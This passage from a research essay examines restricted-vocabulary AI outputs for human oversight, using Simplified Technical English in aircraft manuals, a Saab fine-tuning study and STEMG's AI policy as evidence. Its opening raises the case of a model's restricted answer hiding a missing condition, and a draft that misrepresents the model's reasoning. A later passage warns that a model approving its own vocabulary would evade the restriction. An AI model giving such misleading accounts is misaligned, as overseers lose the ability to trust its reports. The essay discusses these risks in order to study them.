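Those conversions were into JSON, which allowed the model to keep its own words. A controlled lexicon would require it to replace many of them. Suppose that an operator asks whether to start pump P3, and the model's draft reads:

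> The record has V12 open, but the last entry is three days old. Starting P3 is probably safe if nobody has shut V12 since.

If the lexicon has no words for "probably" or "if", the answer might become "P3 is safe to start". Every word is in the lexicon, and the statement contradicts nothing in the ontology. The operator would have no way to know that the answer depended on an old record.

A system could also show the operator the draft. This would reveal the missing condition, but people would be reading unrestricted English again, and the draft might not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Another model could compare the draft with the restricted answer and report anything missing. That would probably catch some omissions, but it would mean relying on a second model whose judgement is also hard to check.

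The alternative is to restrict the reasoning too, which may lower accuracy less in stronger models. In Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored only 2.0% when it had to reason inside masked JSON, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned freely before a masked answer. For Qwen3.5-27B the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON. But the reasoning field allowed any words, so these models had to adapt only to the layout. Reasoning with a few thousand permitted words could be much harder, especially on subjects the vocabulary has few terms for.

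## Controlled English in aircraft manuals: expert judgement and practice

People have written aircraft manuals in Simplified Technical English (STE), a language with a restricted vocabulary, since the 1980s. Researchers have only recently begun to restrict models' vocabulary, so they can draw on STE users' practical experience of maintaining a controlled lexicon. Technical writers who use STE every day have also judged a model's attempts to write in it. STE is not tied to an ontology, so this evidence covers the wording of answers but not checking them with a reasoner.

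### The rules and the dictionary

In 1979, European airlines asked aircraft manufacturers to consider a shared controlled language for maintenance manuals. Some manufacturers wrote in American English, some in British English and some in English as a second language, and many of the mechanics who used the manuals were not native speakers. The first version of the language, now called Simplified Technical English (STE), came out in 1986. The STE Maintenance Group (STEMG) looks after the standard for ASD, a European aerospace and defence association. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and China now require STE in official directives.

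The current edition, Issue 9, dates from January 2025. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary that lists about 900 approved words and about 1,200 words to avoid, with suggested alternatives. Approved words generally have one meaning and one part of speech each. "Fall", for example, refers only to downward movement under gravity, so a writer can't say that the pressure in a pipe falls.

Nieminen (2025), in *Expert in the Loop*, gives examples of the rules:

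| Rule | Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a word only as its approved part of speech | Dim the lights. | Set the lights to the dim position. |
| Avoid complex verb constructions | The temperature must be adjusted. | Adjust the temperature. |
| Use no more than three words in a multi-word noun | forward turbine overheat thermocouple terminal tags | terminal tags on the forward overheat thermocouple of the turbine |

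"Turbine" and "thermocouple" are not among the 900 words. Writers can add technical nouns like these, as well as technical verbs, if they fit the subject categories in the standard. A manual's full vocabulary is therefore much larger than the dictionary.

### Why a word list is not enough

STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that "check" is approved as a noun but not as a verb. A writer may ask a mechanic to "do a check" but not to "check the lights". A program that only compares words with a list would accept both.

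This mistake seems to occur in real manuals. *From Tradition to Innovation?* (Wang and Friginal, 2025) quotes an instruction from a widely used airliner's manual that begins "Check that the main and nose landing gear ground locks are installed". In STE it should begin with "Make sure that".

A program that identifies parts of speech could catch this error, but it would miss "The pressure falls", which uses an approved verb with the wrong meaning. In *SPECIALEX*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) worked with two STEMG experts to test whether language models could detect both kinds of mistake. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, GPT-4o was right 89% and 94% of the time, and Mistral 7B 53% and 72%. Current models would probably do better.

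An older approach avoids the problem by starting with a stored description of the content and looking up the approved way to express it. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* (1994) argues that a rule-based program of this kind could guarantee conforming text if developers built the standard into its grammar and lexicon. A language model has no separate description of the content it is expressing, so masking cannot give the same guarantee.

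### A model trained on Saab's manuals

For a thesis, Nieminen tested a fine-tuned model at Saab, the Swedish defence company, where technical writers turn engineers' notes into STE maintenance manuals for the Gripen fighter aircraft. Nieminen matched 804 procedures from these notes, 502 in English and 302 in Swedish, with the published versions. Three technical writers also prepared 113 examples of other tasks, such as summarising a procedure or replacing an unapproved word. To save time, they edited answers the model gave before fine-tuning. Nieminen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on some of the 917 examples and kept the rest for validation and testing.

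An earlier thesis at Saab had used 25,000 training pairs with artificial source text. That model did well on most automatic measures, but reading its output revealed frequent invented content and repetition. This was one reason Nieminen relied on expert judgement.

Six technical writers acted as judges, including the three who had helped with the training data, though none of them judged an example they had written. Each judge ranked three answers to each of 11 prompts without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model, which came from the base model, and which was a reference answer from a published manual or an expert. Four prompts were the same for everyone and the other seven were unique to each judge, so there were 66 judgements on 46 different prompts.

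| What the judges had to consider | Judgements | Preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| No particular criterion | 12 | 12 (100%) |
| General accuracy | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Helpfulness | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Format | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Compliance with STE | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| All judgements | 66 | 45 (68%) |

Nieminen does not report the first row separately, but it can be derived from the other figures. It covers only two prompts, which all six judges ranked. Without them, the overall preference falls from 68% to 61%. Compliance with STE has the best result among the named criteria, but the sample is small. Eighteen coin tosses would split 13 to 5 or more unevenly about one time in ten.

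The judges agreed fairly well on how to rank the three answers. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.72 across the four shared prompts.

The fine-tuned model's answer came first in 30 of the 66 rankings, the reference answer in 25 and the base model's in 11. This doesn't show that the model writes better than Saab's experts, because the published text had lost its headings and layout when it was extracted for the study, and the experts' own answers had started as base model output that they edited.

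The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. They criticised the base model for writing "initiate" instead of "start" and "terminate" instead of "stop", and praised the fine-tuned model for short instructions with typical STE phrases such as "Make sure". But they found the fine-tuned model's long paragraphs hard to read, whereas the base model usually listed the steps. They also found faults in the published manuals, including inconsistent phrases and sentences with two steps, although the human writers had used a checking tool.

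Both models invented content. The base model added parts to install, misinterpreted an acronym and sometimes named the wrong aircraft. The fine-tuned model never got the aircraft wrong, but one of its answers contained false information about a component. Nieminen concludes that the fine-tuned model invented less overall. This is plausible, but nobody counted the errors, so the conclusion rests on comments and inspection.

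Omissions may matter more for oversight. One answer from the fine-tuned model left out a safety step, and another left out a section on torque values, which specify how tightly to fasten bolts. A judge wrote that another answer had good STE but had lost some of the meaning. As in the experiments on simplifying text for language learners, an answer could comply well with the vocabulary and still lose content.

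A preference study like this can show which model's drafts writers at one company preferred, but not how often either model broke the standard, because a judge can prefer the better of two non-compliant answers. When the judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answer on STE, they gave it an average of only 3.3 out of 5. The test procedures also closely resembled the training data, and all covered removing or installing parts on one type of aircraft. Mistral 7B is now an old model, and Nieminen did not give it the STE dictionary. A current model with the dictionary and rules in its instructions might do as well without fine-tuning.

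### What the maintenance group says about AI

STEMG set out its position on AI in June 2026, in *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The group accepts that AI can help with drafting, translation and terminology, but says it should assist human authors, not replace them. It says automated compliance checks currently vary in accuracy, and recommends developing benchmarks for AI systems that write or translate STE. It also worries that AI could weaken control over terminology and make it harder to trace where content came from.

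This is a policy statement with no test results. STEMG also has an interest in keeping its standard and its trained writers central, but the Saab results support its caution. The benchmark by Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi meets part of the need, but it covers only the dictionary, not the other writing rules. A fuller benchmark should probably also test whether a rewritten procedure keeps every step, number and warning.

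STEMG's *Tools for STE* warns that a checker cannot determine whether a text makes sense. "Put the fuel into the tire" could pass a check of its words and grammar. A reasoner might reject it, but only if an ontology recorded what tires can contain. A checker also cannot verify compliance with some of STE's own rules, such as the rule that a paragraph must begin with its topic sentence.

Checkers also flag correct text as wrong, especially when it contains technical nouns that a company has not entered in its database. STEMG therefore advises companies to train writers in STE itself, since otherwise they may not recognise when an error message is wrong. Similarly, someone supervising a model who saw only "passed" or "failed" would need to understand the rules to know how much that result meant.

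### How to add words

Anyone can propose a change to STE's general dictionary, but STEMG has to approve it, and new editions usually come out every three years, with the next due in January 2028. A company can add technical terms much sooner if they fit the standard's categories and come from sources such as engineering drawings or official glossaries. STEMG suggests that the company validate each term before adding it to the database and make one person responsible for the database.

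The general dictionary has changed slowly. Zambrini and Chiarello, in *Lexical Management in a Controlled Dictionary* (2026), compared about 700 entries beginning with A, B or C across 13 editions. Between 65% and 75% had not changed substantially since 1986, and in another 15% to 25% only the definitions had been refined. Most new entries were for words that writers should not use. Zambrini and Chiarello belong to STEMG, but anyone with the old editions could repeat the comparison.

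Words sometimes change status. "Activate" was unapproved from the first edition until 2025, when STEMG accepted it with a narrower meaning. "Compound" moved out of the dictionary in 2017 and became a technical noun. ASD reports that Issue 9 revised 555 dictionary entries, about a quarter of the total, although many revisions may have been minor. A model trained on older manuals could keep using a word as an earlier edition defined it, so developers would need to update both the model and the checker.

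This history suggests that a general assistant could have a small, stable core vocabulary and a faster way to add specialist terms. Kuhn notes that Boeing extended the aircraft standard in the 1990s for use beyond aviation. But most of the words added to an assistant's lexicon would be specialist terms, which would also express much of the factual content. If the model could approve its own terms, the vocabulary would barely restrict what it could say. It would be safer to let the model propose terms for a person to define, or to take terms only from established ontologies.

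The list of unapproved words is also worth copying because it gives writers alternatives, although an alternative may have a slightly different meaning. *From Specification to Standard* (Zambrini and Chiarello, 2025) gives the example of replacing "may" with "can". "The valve may be open" usually means that the speaker doesn't know whether it is open, while "The valve can be open" suggests that it is able or allowed to be. A model that swapped the words automatically could remove a warning about its own uncertainty.

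STE's success can show only so much about a general assistant. STEMG says that the language is not intended for general-purpose writing, and recommends that its writers have advanced English and good technical knowledge of their subject. These writers can also rewrite a whole sentence when the obvious word is unavailable. The writers at Saab said that understanding the engineers' notes often took more time than any other part of the job, and that they sometimes had to depart from the approved words, so even experts in a narrow field don't find the list sufficient for everything.

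### Whether readers understand more

STE is meant to help readers, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviews five experiments from the 1990s that compared ordinary maintenance instructions with versions in an early form of STE. Comprehension improved overall in two of them, but the benefit was confined to difficult texts. The other three found no significant improvement, and readers did not work significantly faster in any of the five.

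In the most relevant of these tests, *Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards* (1996), Chervak, Drury and Ouellette gave 175 working aircraft technicians easy or difficult instructions, in simplified or ordinary English, and tested their comprehension. Simplified English helped most with the difficult instructions and among non-native speakers. But the two experiments in the review that tested only non-native speakers found no significant benefit. One of them, Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (1998), tested students training as electronics technicians.

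These results are old, and a small study can miss a real benefit. They give some reason to expect that controlled English would help people understand complicated answers, and less reason to expect much improvement on simple ones. They do not show whether readers would notice if a model left something out, because human writers prepared the texts and the experiments tested how well people understood what the texts said.

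Shortening a message too much can also make it harder to understand. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which pilots responded about a second faster to synthetic-voice warnings in full sentences, such as "The fuel pressure is low", than to two-word warnings such as "Fuel low", even though the sentences took longer to play. The effect may differ for written text, but it is a reason to give people short, complete sentences instead of bare ontology terms.
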